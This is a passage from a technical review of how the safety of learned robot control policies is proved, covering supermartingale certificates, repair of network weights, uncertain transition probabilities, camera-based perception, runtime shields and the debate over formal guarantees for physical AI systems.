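| State | Collision probability | V | Expected V after the next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.0105 | 1 | 0.5 × 1.9 + 0.05 × 1 = 1 |
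| N | 0.02 | 1.9 | 0.02 × 95 = 1.9 |
| Goal | 0 | 0 | (task over) |
| Collision | 1 | 95 | (task over) |

V starts at 1 and equals 95 in a collision, so the risk is at most 1/95, or about 0.0105. Here the bound equals the true risk.

In this table V stays constant on average, so ε is 0. According to Žikelić and colleagues, that is enough to prove safety, and V is then what control engineers call a stochastic barrier function. It doesn't prove that the robot reaches its goal, because V also stays constant if the robot parks for good before getting there.

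With q = 0.045, the arm has a certificate for both. Let V be 1 at F, 20.05 at N, 0 at the goal and 1,000 in a collision. From F, the expected next value is 0.045 × 20.05 + 0.0955 × 1, or about 0.998. From N, it is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. The expected value of V falls by at least 0.002 from both states, which proves that the arm reaches the goal without a collision with probability at least 0.999.

The value of 20.05 at N is slightly higher than the true collision probability divided by 0.001, but the proof works with any function that meets the conditions. This is the main advantage in continuous spaces, where it is impossible to solve one equation per state, but a program can guess a function and check it.

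The idea comes from Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that systems without randomness are stable. The value of a Lyapunov function falls at every step, so the system can never return to a higher level. Random disturbances can occasionally push a robot to a higher level, so a supermartingale has to fall only on average.

### The learner and the verifier

Žikelić and colleagues represent V as a second neural network and find it in a loop:

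1. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a first policy.
2. A program called the learner trains V to meet the three conditions on a set of sample states. It can adjust the policy at the same time.
3. A second program, the verifier, checks the conditions over the whole state space.
4. If a condition fails somewhere, the verifier adds states from that place to the sample set, and the learner trains again. If all the conditions hold, the policy has its proof.

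The verifier computes the expected change in V only at the points of a grid. To cover the states in between, it uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change as its input changes. Multiplying and adding the constants of V, the policy and the robot's dynamics gives a number K. If every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point, it is enough that at each relevant grid point

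expected next V < present V − τK

For example, with K = 20 and τ = 0.001, a fall of more than 0.02 at a grid point guarantees a fall at all states around it. To bound the expected value, the verifier divides the possible disturbances into cells, takes the highest V that each cell can lead to, and weights it by the cell's probability.

Žikelić and colleagues used two hidden layers of 128 neurons in both networks and proved success probabilities of at least 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for a pendulum and 90.4% for a robot that must avoid two obstacles. These were the highest values the program could prove in the three hours allowed for each attempt, and the policies may have been safer.

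### Steep functions and fine grids

A risk bound of 10% requires V to rise from 1 to 10 between the starting states and the unsafe ones. A bound of 0.1% requires a rise to 1,000 over the same distance, and a bound of one in a million requires a rise to a million. A steeper V has a larger K and therefore needs a finer grid.

In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) therefore train the network to output the logarithm of V. The logarithm has to rise only from 0 to 6.9 for a risk of one in a thousand, and to 13.8 for one in a million. In their worked example, with a required probability of 99.99%, the grid can be over 60 times coarser in each dimension, so a two-dimensional grid needs over 3,600 times fewer points. They also compute smaller Lipschitz constants and refine the grid only where the check fails.

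Their networks had three hidden layers of 128 neurons. The highest probabilities they proved of reaching the target safely were:

| Task | State dimensions | Proved probability | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks, including the pendulum and obstacle avoidance | 2 | 99.9999% | 42 to 175 seconds |
| Triple integrator, a linear system | 3 | 99.9999% | 7.6 minutes |
| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 6.7 minutes |
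| Preliminary test | 4 | 99.99% | up to 90 minutes, in 5 of 10 attempts |

This is a large advance on the earlier figures of 90% to 93%. Supporting a failure probability of one in a million by testing would take 3 million runs without a failure, but here a computer proved it in less than three minutes for a known model. All these proofs put the failure probability well below the arm's bound of 0.001.

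But the computation required grows quickly with the number of dimensions. A uniform grid with 100 points per dimension has 10,000 points in two dimensions and 100 million in four. The seven-joint arm has 14 dimensions when speeds are included, so it would need 10^28 points. Refining the grid only where necessary reduces the number of points, but Badings and colleagues still name the number of dimensions as the method's main limit.

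### Certificates from ordinary learning

Training V to satisfy all these conditions is difficult, but reinforcement learning already produces a value function, which gives the expected total reward from each state. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a suitable reward, this function can be turned into a certificate.

Suppose the arm always detours, stays at the goal once it gets there, and earns 1 for every step from its arrival onward. With a discount of 0.9 per move, the value is 10 at the goal and about 8.9 at F. Subtracting these values from 10 gives a function W that is 0 at the goal and about 1.1 at F. After one move from F, the expected value of W is 0.1 × 1.1, or about 0.11. W therefore falls on average until the arm reaches the goal, which proves that the arm reaches it with probability 1.

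The theory covers continuous states, stochastic policies, and many requirements besides reaching a goal. But it certifies only policies that meet their requirement with probability 1, so it could not certify an arm that takes the direct route even occasionally. Abate and colleagues tested it on finite grids, where they could solve for the values exactly. For a large continuous problem, a network would have to approximate the value function, and a verifier would still have to check the approximation.

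### Which randomness a proof covers

The arm's risk depends on randomness in both its policy and its environment, but most of the methods handle only one. Bacci and Parker model randomness only in the policy, although they say their model could easily include some in the environment. The experiments by Vinzent and colleagues, Žikelić and colleagues, and Badings and colleagues have randomness only in the environment.

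A supermartingale doesn't require this division. The expected next value of V can be an average over both the robot's actions and the disturbances, as in the arm's table. In principle, a verifier could also treat the random vector in a flow-matching policy as one more disturbance. But the vector can have many dimensions, and dividing its space into cells would then be as hard as dividing the state space.

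Developers could also remove the randomness first and verify the resulting policy. This works well when actions are continuous, such as joint speeds, and the robot can take the average action. When the robot chooses from a short list of actions, the greedy policy switches abruptly from one to another at some boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant and the grid argument of Žikelić and colleagues no longer applies. The softmax version changes smoothly but is random again.

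### Repairing the weights

When a network fails a check, its developer can try to change the weights, at the risk of altering actions that were already safe.

*Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2024) repaired policies learned from human demonstrations. In one example, a policy drove a simulated robot, and about 39% of its paths led to collisions. A second model predicted collisions from the sensor readings and the chosen action. The repair program adjusted the policy's weights to keep its actions close to the original ones while penalising predicted collisions, and increased the penalty until every recorded sample passed.

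The method was also used on a real lower-leg prosthesis, where it limited how fast the action changed and how much pressure the device put on the wearer's foot. A model predicted the pressure because measuring it during use would be expensive.

This guarantee covers only the recorded samples, and it holds only as far as the predictions are right. A state between two samples can still be unsafe. Majd and colleagues suggest running a network verifier over a wider region and, if a state fails, adding it to the samples.

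*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) builds its method around that loop. One step searches for starting states that lead to harm, and the other changes the policy's weights until it is safe from those states. If the search always finds a failure when one exists and the loop ends, the final policy is safe from all starting states. But the loop may never end, because fixing one failure can cause another. The method is for environments without randomness, and the paper includes no experiments.

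Cascioli, Jain and colleagues note in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* that earlier work on network repair corrects only single decisions. They first trace an unsafe run back to its fault, the decision after which safety was no longer certain. For the cart, this would be the decision that made it too fast to stop before the wall.

Their policies consist of decision trees instead of neural networks. Each state uses only one leaf in each tree, so a repair changes far fewer numbers. If the state space is finite and a safe policy exists, the loop finds one, given enough time and memory. The researchers do not prove this for infinite spaces, and they leave limits on the probability of harm to future work.

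The learner in Žikelić's loop can also repair the policy by adjusting its weights along with V, and a successful repair comes with a probability bound. Žikelić and colleagues started from three policies with very little training. None could be verified with its weights fixed. When the learner could change the weights, the bound reached 96.7% for the two-dimensional system and 80.9% for the obstacle task, but the pendulum still failed. The loop therefore needs a reasonably good starting policy. It also has no term for keeping the new policy close to the old one.

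### What each method assumes and how far it reaches

The table compares the largest or most demanding cases in these studies.

| Method | What it assumes | Source of chance | Largest case | What was proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision (Marzari and colleagues) | A range for each input | None, or noise in the inputs | Networks for simulated landing and aircraft collision avoidance | The action in one region, not the whole run |
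| Interval model (Bacci and Parker) | Exact dynamics, a few discrete actions, a time limit | Policy | 4 state variables, 2 layers of 64 neurons | Risk of at most 3.1% in 7 steps |
| Predicate abstraction (Vinzent and colleagues) | Integer states, known probabilities | Environment | 8 blocks with 2 layers of 32 neurons, or 4 blocks with 2 layers of 64 | Risk above 95% for 8 blocks, 17–19% for 4 |
| Supermartingale (Badings and colleagues) | Known smooth dynamics and disturbances | Environment | 4 state dimensions, 3 layers of 128 neurons | Success of at least 99.99%, in half the attempts |
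| Weight repair (Majd and colleagues) | Recorded samples, an accurate prediction model | None | A real leg prosthesis | Limits met on the samples only |

Certificates come closest to what a developer of the arm would need, because they cover a continuous space, have no time limit and have proved risks below 0.001. To use one today, the developer would have to describe the robot and its surroundings with about four numbers and know how those numbers change. A seven-joint arm alone takes 14 numbers, and the obstacle, a person or a camera image would add more.

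## How far a proof holds in an unstructured environment

The proof that the repaired arm collides in at most one task in a thousand is a calculation from a table of transition probabilities. The model gap is the difference between that table and a real arm in somebody's kitchen. The proof assumes that the probabilities are right, the robot senses its state correctly, the requirement covers the harms that matter, and the model covers the conditions in the kitchen. Its conclusion applies to the real arm only if all four assumptions hold. Marzari and colleagues list model mismatch as an open problem in the field, because most verification methods assume that the dynamics are known or closely approximated.

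### Transition probabilities from data

Suppose the collision probability of 0.02 at N came from 2 collisions in 100 passes. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, then runs from about 0.002 to 0.07 at 95% confidence. The repair set q to 0.045, which gives a risk of 0.001 if the collision probability is 0.02. If it is actually 0.07, the risk is 0.07 × 0.045 / 0.9045, or about 0.0035. The arm's risk would then be more than three times its bound, even though every step of the proof is correct.

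One answer is to prove the bound for every value in the confidence intervals, by using them as the limits on the transition probabilities in an interval MDP. The table shows how this affects the result for the arm if the observed collision rate stays at 2% while the number of passes grows.

| Collisions at N | 95% interval | Worst-case risk at q = 0.045 | Largest q that meets the bound | Expected steps at that q |
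|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | 0.002 to 0.070 | 0.0035 | 0.013 | 4.41 |
| 20 in 1,000 | 0.012 to 0.031 | 0.0015 | 0.029 | 4.36 |
| 200 in 10,000 | 0.017 to 0.023 | 0.0011 | 0.039 | 4.34 |
| Known exactly | 0.02 | 0.0010 | 0.045 | 4.32 |

Even with only 100 passes, the extra caution adds just 0.09 steps per task, because the model contains a detour with zero risk. But that zero is also an estimate. After 100 detours without a collision, the true risk of a detour could still be as high as 3%, and no policy could then be proven to meet the bound. Proving that always detouring meets the bound takes over 3,300 collision-free detours, more than the 2,995 collision-free runs needed to test the finished policy directly.

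A model reduces the number of test runs needed when harm requires several failures at once. Suppose the arm hits someone only if its camera misses them and a separate proximity sensor also fails. After 115 trials of each device without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that neither fails more than 3.2% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability of both is at most 0.001. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the same reasoning for cars with redundant sensors. The reduction depends entirely on independence, which, as Butler and Finelli pointed out, takes many runs to confirm.

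Large models also need more data for each probability, because all the confidence intervals have to hold at once. With 1,000 unknown probabilities, the simplest correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error by 1,000. Showing that any one transition has a probability below 0.001 then takes about 9,900 visits to its starting state without that transition occurring.

### Learning the dynamics with a stated confidence

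Unlike counting, which treats every state separately, a learned model can generalise from one state to its neighbours. In *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2024) learn the robot's dynamics with a network whose weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. Like Bacci and Parker's method, theirs works backwards through regions of the state space. It computes a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal safely within a fixed number of steps. Where the data leave the weights uncertain, the predictions spread out and the provable bound gets weaker.

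The method from Wicker and colleagues can also search for policies with high certified probabilities. In a navigation task, the policies it found had certified probabilities eight to nine times higher than those of policies from deep reinforcement learning. The policies it finds are sensibly cautious, since they keep the robot out of regions where nobody knows how it will move. However, the researchers say that the method does not yet scale to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning environments.

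The bound is valid only for the weight distribution that training produced, and computing that distribution requires approximations. The calculation also draws new weights at every time step, as if the laws of motion changed while the robot moved. Suppose the model gives a 50% chance that a door is locked, and the robot tries the handle ten times. Drawing new weights for each attempt gives a 99.9% chance of getting through, but the correct figure is 50% because a locked door stays locked.

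### Dropping models that observation refutes

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) start with several possible models. Each consists of differential equations for the environment, a control program and a machine-checked proof that the program keeps the system safe. The robot takes only actions that are safe under every remaining model and discards a model as soon as an observation contradicts it.

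If the cart approaches a wall at 3 m/s and its brakes might achieve 2, 4 or 8 m/s², it must at first brake 2.25 metres from the wall, the distance the weakest brakes require. Once it has measured a deceleration of 4 m/s², it can drop the other two models and brake at about 1.1 metres. One version of the algorithm gives priority to actions that help rule out models, which shortens the cautious phase. The designer can add a model with what Fulton and Platzer call a verification-preserving update, which changes the equations, the control program and the proof together.

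The guarantee requires one of the initial models to be accurate. If a wet floor limits braking to 1 m/s², the cart needs 4.5 metres to stop and none of the proofs applies. A monitor might detect the mismatch, though perhaps too late for the cart to stop. The guarantee also requires every state to have at least one action that all remaining models allow, which becomes harder to satisfy as the designer adds models.

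It takes much longer to refute a claimed probability than a claimed braking force. Even if the arm never collided at N, it would take 149 passes to reject a collision probability of 0.02 at 95% confidence.

### Sensing the state through a camera

All these methods need the robot's state, which a household robot has to infer from images. Even at 8 × 16 pixels with 256 grey levels, about 10^308 different images are possible. Nearly all of them are noise, and nobody can write down which ones look like a kitchen.

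*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses a second network to define which images are plausible for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera on its wing. This second network, a generator, turns the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two random numbers into an image of the runway. The generator and controller together form a network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

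The analysis divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each, and computed which cells the aircraft could reach next. If the aircraft starts on the runway with a fairly small heading error, it provably stays on the runway. It gets close to the centre within 16 seconds if its initial heading error is below 10 degrees.

This guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. The 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator and showed a single 200-metre stretch of one runway, so the proof doesn't cover a fuel truck on the runway. Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could make. A small distance is reassuring, but the controller could still steer differently on the real image. They also had to exclude about a third of the range of the random numbers, because the generator often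 produced flawed images near the edges of that range.

The case was heavily simplified to make it checkable. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the original colour images had 200 × 360 pixels, and a smaller network replaced the first image generator. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) instead bounds how the image changes when the view changes geometrically. A slight turn of the camera alters many pixels together, which a per-pixel noise limit represents poorly.

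### Modelling the errors of perception

Other researchers model how often perception is wrong instead of modeling the images. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) estimates the error rate with binomial confidence intervals and uses logistic regression to make it vary smoothly with state variables such as distance. The resulting model is provably pessimistic with high probability if the models of control and motion are also pessimistic. The case studies test emergency braking, including with a realistic object detector in a driving simulator.

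An average error rate doesn't show whether errors come in runs. Suppose a detector misses a person in 10% of camera frames, and the car hits them only after five misses in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability of five misses in a row is 0.00001. If the detector misses every frame in low sun, which occurs 10% of the time, and none otherwise, the probability is 0.1. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate error model for each environmental condition, which would expose this difference, but only if someone had thought to include low sun as a condition and collected data in it.

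In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) connect the error model to the environment where the robot will work. They record true and estimated states over many runs and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of each observed error in each cell of the state space. They use these intervals to build an interval MDP, which they check with a tool such as PRISM or Storm. This gives a nested guarantee. With confidence 1 − α, the model contains the real system, and if it does, a run is safe with probability at least 1 − β.

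In one published case study, a simulated car estimates its position from images as it rocks back and forth to climb a hill. The formula divides α among the 11 possible errors in a cell but not among the roughly 1,000 cells. The confidence that every interval is right would therefore be lower than 1 − α unless the developer also divides α among the cells.

For a new environment, Peper and colleagues collect new runs and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that its error rates lie inside the old intervals. Wider intervals raise this probability but weaken the safety bound, β. If γ is 0.05 and β is 0.001, the probability of an unsafe run could be as high as 0.051, and nearly all of that limit comes from uncertainty about the model.

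The paper's formal guarantee for a new place uses the cell with the lowest confidence. In practice, the paper uses the median over all cells instead, because cells with little data would otherwise dominate. The median separated familiar from changed environments in its experiments, but it could easily miss a camera that fails only beside a glass door, since that affects just a few cells.

### Harms that the requirement leaves out

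The arm's requirement covers only collisions with one obstacle. Suppose the detour passes over the edge of a table, and the arm spills its cup of coffee in one detour out of 50. With q = 0.5, the arm averages 0.53 detours per task. Repair lowers the collision risk but raises this average to 1.06, so spills rise from about 1.1% to 2.1% of tasks.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as Goodhart's law, under which a measure that tracks harm well in normal use may stop tracking it once a system optimises for the measure. In their example of a household robot, the requirement is that no harm comes to humans, which is far from being a formula. Hand-written requirements for limited properties, such as the arm's collision bound, rank fourth from the bottom on their eight-level scale of specifications. The top level would encode everything people might want in every context.

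The obvious remedy is to add requirements, which also means adding the states and probabilities needed to express each one. A requirement about spilling, for example, involves modelling how full the cup is.

### When the place leaves the model

The model assigns probability zero to a dog it doesn't include, so checking the arm's equations can't reveal the omission. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for such errors explicitly. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a requirement proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

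For a task of 200 steps, keeping this part of the risk below 0.001 requires an ε of at most five in a million. Supporting that by counting would take about 600,000 steps in which the model fits, or 3,000 tasks. Testing the robot without a proof would take about as many clean runs. But the data about the model still count if the robot gets a new policy that visits the same situations, whereas clean runs of the old policy do not.

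The model can also allow for behaviour without assigning it a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues propose representing people by a set of possible behaviours and proving the requirement for all of them. Nobody then has to estimate how often a child runs towards the robot, but the robot must always be ready for it. If the robot needs half a second to stop and a person may move at 2 m/s in any direction, it has to begin braking whenever someone comes within a metre, so it would get little done in a narrow kitchen.

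### Diffusion, transformer and vision-language-action policies

The policies that work best in unstructured environments are the hardest to verify. Manganaris and colleagues see this as a basic conflict because the growing complexity that makes household robots viable also limits confidence in them. As of late 2026, there seems to be no end-to-end safety proof of a full-size vision-language-action policy.

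Transformers are hard to verify because of their architecture as well as their size. The verifiers from the previous section work best on networks built from linear pieces, and a transformer's attention mechanism isn't built that way. Marzari and colleagues list a tool that can bound a transformer's response to small input changes, but they mark it as not ready for reinforcement learning policies. Transformers also respond to a history of observations, so the verifier has to cover the possible histories as well as the current image.

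For diffusion and flow-matching policies, a verifier has to carry its bounds through every step from noise to action. If each step widens the range of possible outputs by half, ten steps widen it about 58-fold. Gross and Spieker's method would avoid this step-by-step bounding, but it needs a finite list of states, which camera images don't provide.

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, call end-to-end verification of such policies infeasible with current tools and verify a small part instead. In their design, FEARL, a large model reads the images and instructions and outputs a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 neurons combines these with simple sensor readings, such as laser distances, and chooses the action. The verifier checks the small network for every list the large model could send, so the result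 holds even if the large model hallucinates.

In simulation, the verifier certified between 78.9% and 99.4% of the small network's input space, in less than an hour for each task. A shield, which is a component that replaces dangerous actions while the robot runs, covered the rest:

| Task | Certified share of inputs | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
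|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D playground | 99.4% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor navigation, custom model | 78.9% | 1.3% | 0% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor navigation, vision-language-action model | 91.2% | 2.7% | 0% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor navigation | 82.7% | 1.6% | 0% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

With the vision-language-action model, the shield changed only 1.13% of the actions, but the success rate fell by 12 percentage points. Apparently, replacing a few actions at the wrong moments can make a task fail.

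The certificate also covers only single decisions, and up to 0.5% of the certified region may be unsafe. That percentage is measured by volume in the input space, and a robot doesn't spend its time evenly across that volume. If it spends all its time in 1% of the space, the paper's formula allows violations in up to 39% of steps (0.005 × 100 × 0.789). Violations were much rarer in the experiments, but the proof doesn't guarantee that result.

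On a real wheeled robot, none of the 18 runs with the shield had a collision, compared with 27.8% of runs without it. The success rate was 61.1% in both cases. With so few runs, we can be 95% confident only that the collision rate with the shield is below about 15%. Corsi and colleagues also note that the sensors must be properly calibrated and that the method cannot yet express harms that take visual understanding to recognize, such as leaving a glass too close to the edge of a table.

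Other recent work also builds checks around the large model. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) uses a vision-language-action model only to propose actions, because the model does not represent the consequences of its actions and cannot abstain. *LEAP* (2026), which uses the proof language Lean for robot control, observes that a robot normally discovers that an action from these models is invalid only by carrying it out. It finds the same weakness in language models that call robot tools or write control programs.

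### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of dangerous AI systems to supply a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee. They argue that testing cannot provide enough confidence, because conditions change after deployment and adversaries look for inputs that testers missed. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years and better theory helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade.

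They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. They also argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. This second argument seems right, and it applies equally to test results, which depend on assumptions about sampling. Finally, they suggest that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably, the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument has little force for a household robot, which can hurt someone without any plan.

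In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that strong guarantees about physical systems are out of reach in the near term. His main example is the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out certain software faults before it landed on Mars. This did not guarantee that the landing would succeed. By the figures he cites, about half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

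Dickson also objects that a model needs data about the initial state of the world, a requirement Dalrymple and colleagues mention only in a footnote. For a robot arm, this objection is stronger than the one about unknown physics, because engineers know the equations of a moving arm very well but don't know where the toy is lying. Dickson adds that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them, which applies to any robot with worn joints or a recent software update.

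Some of Dickson's criticism goes too far. He describes the advocates as seeking guaranteed failure rates of zero, but the definition by Dalrymple and colleagues also accepts an upper bound on the probability of harm. One commenter called parts of his post a straw man because Dickson demands simulations of whole human bodies, when the proposal included narrower goals, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects, as Dickson does, that some proposed proofs require biology far beyond current science. He welcomes formally verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for other safety work.

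Steve Omohundro, who had proposed provably safe systems with Max Tegmark, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers should design systems to be verifiable. He also argued that physicists already have a complete formal theory of everyday phenomena and that engineering disciplines have reliable models built on it. Another commenter disputed the connection between that theory and the engineering models. In practice, engineers fill the gaps between fundamental physics and their working models with measurements and generous safety margins.

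A further reply in the thread separates proofs about a program from proofs about its effects on everything else. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but proving that it never triggers an unknown fault in somebody else's server would require a description of that server and its faults. Similarly, a proof about a robot's effects in a home might require a description of unknown hazards such as a loose shelf or a nervous dog.

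Omohundro's advice about design is the most useful part of the exchange for robots. If the arm's motors are too weak to injure anyone, a proof about the motors needs no model of where people stand. The small network in FEARL follows the same idea. But a robot that has to lift a person out of bed needs strong motors, so its proof has to include a model of the person.

### Cheaper proofs

Omohundro correctly expected AI systems to make proofs much easier to produce. By late 2026, teams of AI agents were writing long machine-checked proofs in days. Dickson conceded that AI would probably help with proving but doubted that it would soon help as much with modelling and specification.

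If proofs took little work to produce, it would be practical to verify a robot's policy again after every update, or separately for each customer's home, as Pathak and colleagues' scheme requires. Developers could also check larger sets of models. AI may help with the modelling too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as readable programs, although they name predictive accuracy as a main challenge.

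A proof checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from the premises. If one premise is that the arm collides in 2% of its passes near the obstacle, the checker accepts it whether that figure came from 100 passes, 10,000 passes or a guess. The arm's proof was only a few lines long, and even if producing it took no effort, the interval for the collision rate would still run from 0.002 to 0.07. Narrowing that interval requires more passes near the obstacle.

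## Evidence gathered after deployment

Once a robot is in use, it passes near obstacles many more times than its developers could arrange, and in the place where it has to be safe. Its developers can use this experience to recheck the policy or to warn people when the policy is failing. They can also have the robot block dangerous actions as they arise.

*Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) explains why checks before delivery are not enough for a robot that learns from its users. The rules then in preparation for robots that work beside people required experts to assess the finished hardware, software, workplace and task, but a robot that learns new tasks on the job is never finished. The paper therefore takes up a proposal called "just-in-time certification", in which engineers write the safety requirements in a form that a program can check,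 and the program checks each new behaviour when the robot adopts it. The program only has to examine the behaviour the robot has learned, rather than the huge number it could have learned.

### A second check in the owner's home

The factory-to-home procedure in *A Case for Robust AI in Robotics* applies this idea to a household robot. Pathak and colleagues describe it roughly as follows:

1. At the factory, the robot watches a trainer and learns its part of the task in simulation.
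2. A program checks the policy against the PCTL requirement. If the policy fails, experts change the rewards and train it again. The robot ships only after it passes.
3. In the home, the robot watches its user and learns again in simulation. The user can also change the rewards.
4. The program checks the new policy. If it fails, the program repairs it and checks the result.
5. If the policy passes, the robot uses it. If the user's changes have made the robot unsafe, it resets. If no safe policy is available, it must not operate.

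The second check uses data from the user, so it tests the policy against a model of this home. For the arm, suppose the factory ships the repaired policy with q = 0.045, which just meets the bound of 0.001:

| Situation in the home | Risk before repair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same as at the factory | 0.0010 | The arm keeps its policy |
| The owner rewards speed, and q rises to 0.2 | 0.0043 | Repair brings q back to 0.045 |
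| The obstacle is closer, with a collision chance of 0.05 at N | 0.0025 | Repair lowers q to 0.018 |
| Each detour has a collision chance of 0.002 | 0.0031 | No policy passes, so the arm must not operate |

In the second row, repair undoes the owner's change because the factory policy already used all the permitted risk. An owner can make the arm faster only if the factory leaves some risk unused or the home is safer than the factory model.

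In 2015, Pathak and colleagues tested the procedure on a robot working with a person. They wanted to know whether they could verify that the probability of a collision was negligible, and whether repair still worked after a user had tuned the robot. The abstract gives these aims but no collision probabilities.

The check in the home is hard to do well because the robot has little data there. Watching the user do the task 20 times provides little evidence about rare harm, even if nothing goes wrong. The program therefore has to take most of its probabilities from the factory, including some that may be wrong for this home.

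Eder and colleagues conclude that even if a demonstration is safe, the safety assessment may need repeating for the movement a robot learns from it. They describe a robot that learned from a person how to swing up a pendulum but moved its hand quite differently, because its hand and grip were different from the person's.

### Robots that keep learning

How often a robot can update its policy depends on how long each check takes. The greedy algorithm can repair a small finite model within minutes, so a robot could repeat the check every night. Verifying a neural network can take hours. A robot that changes its weights after every task would then either spend nearly all its time waiting for approval or run unchecked policies. It can avoid both by running the last approved policy while a program checks the new one. This works only while the home still matches the model used to approve the old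 policy.

If the nightly check is statistical, repeating it makes it more likely that an unsafe policy will pass by chance at some point, as with repeated checks during training. An exact calculation on a finite model doesn't have this problem, although an error in the model would affect every check in the same way.

Another approach is to constrain the robot while it learns. The guarantee from Fulton and Platzer covers the learning process as well as the final policy. As long as one of its models is accurate, the robot can change its policy any number of times without a new proof.

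### Computing a shield

To compute a shield from an MDP, a model checker first finds m(s), the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from state s. The risk of taking action a in state s and behaving as safely as possible afterwards is

r(s, a) = Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · m(s′)

A probabilistic shield allows an action only if this risk is at or below a threshold. For the arm, m is 0.02 at N and 0 at F, because from F the arm can always detour. The direct route from F therefore has a risk of 0.02, and the detour has a risk of 0. With a threshold of 0.001, the shield blocks the direct route.

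At N, the only action has a risk of 0.02, so a strict threshold would leave the arm with no permitted action. The shield needs to either allow the least risky action when every action is above the threshold or compare each action with the safest one available in that state.

The threshold applies to each decision separately, so the allowed risks still add up over a task. The designer can limit the total by lowering the threshold or adding the remaining risk budget to the state.

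Other shields ignore probabilities and guard against every possible outcome. The program marks all harmful states as unsafe. It then marks every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until there are no more states to mark. The shield allows only actions that cannot lead to a marked state. For the arm, this also blocks the direct route, since N can lead to a collision. But if the detour had even a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, the program would mark F as well, and the shield would allow no action. Almost any action in an unstructured environment could conceivably go wrong, so a threshold on risk is more practical.

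### When the detector misses the obstacle

So far, the shield has known exactly where the arm is. Suppose instead that it relies on a detector that misses the obstacle in 5% of cases, independently each time. When the detector works, the shield replaces the direct move with a detour. The arm with q = 0.5 then goes direct with probability 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, and its risk is

0.02 × 0.025 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.025) ≈ 0.00055

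This is about 19 times lower than the original 0.0105 and meets the bound. The result depends on what the shield does after blocking a move:

| Learned policy | Risk without a shield | Shield replaces the move with a detour | Shield blocks the move and the arm chooses again |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5 | 0.0105 | 0.00055 | 0.00105 |
| q = 1 (always direct) | 0.02 | 0.0011 | 0.02 |

If the shield only blocks the move, the arm that always takes the direct path keeps trying until the detector misses the obstacle. This takes 20 attempts on average, and the final risk is the same as without a shield.

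With replacement, the arm meets its bound under any policy if the detector misses at most 4.5% of cases. The developer can support that figure at 95% confidence with 65 detector tests and no misses, whereas testing a single policy takes 2,995 clean runs. The result remains valid when the arm learns something new, but it depends on the model's collision chances of 0.02 at N and 0 on the detour.

The risk in a particular home also depends on how the detector's misses are distributed. If the detector always fails in 5% of homes, perhaps because the obstacle there is made of glass, and never fails elsewhere, the average risk is still about 0.0005. But in those homes the arm's risk is 0.0105, the same as with no shield.

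### Shields for neural network policies

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) studied what a shield adds to a policy that already seems safe. They trained over 250 policies for each of two simulated navigation tasks and selected the five best for each task. In Particle World, where a robot crosses a flat area with obstacles, none of the five had a collision in 100 random trials. For each of these five policies, a neural network verifier still found inputs that made it act unsafely.

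Later measurements without a shield gave collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. If these are the percentages of runs with a collision, each policy had a 54% to 81% chance of completing 100 trials without one, so the collision-free results are unsurprising.

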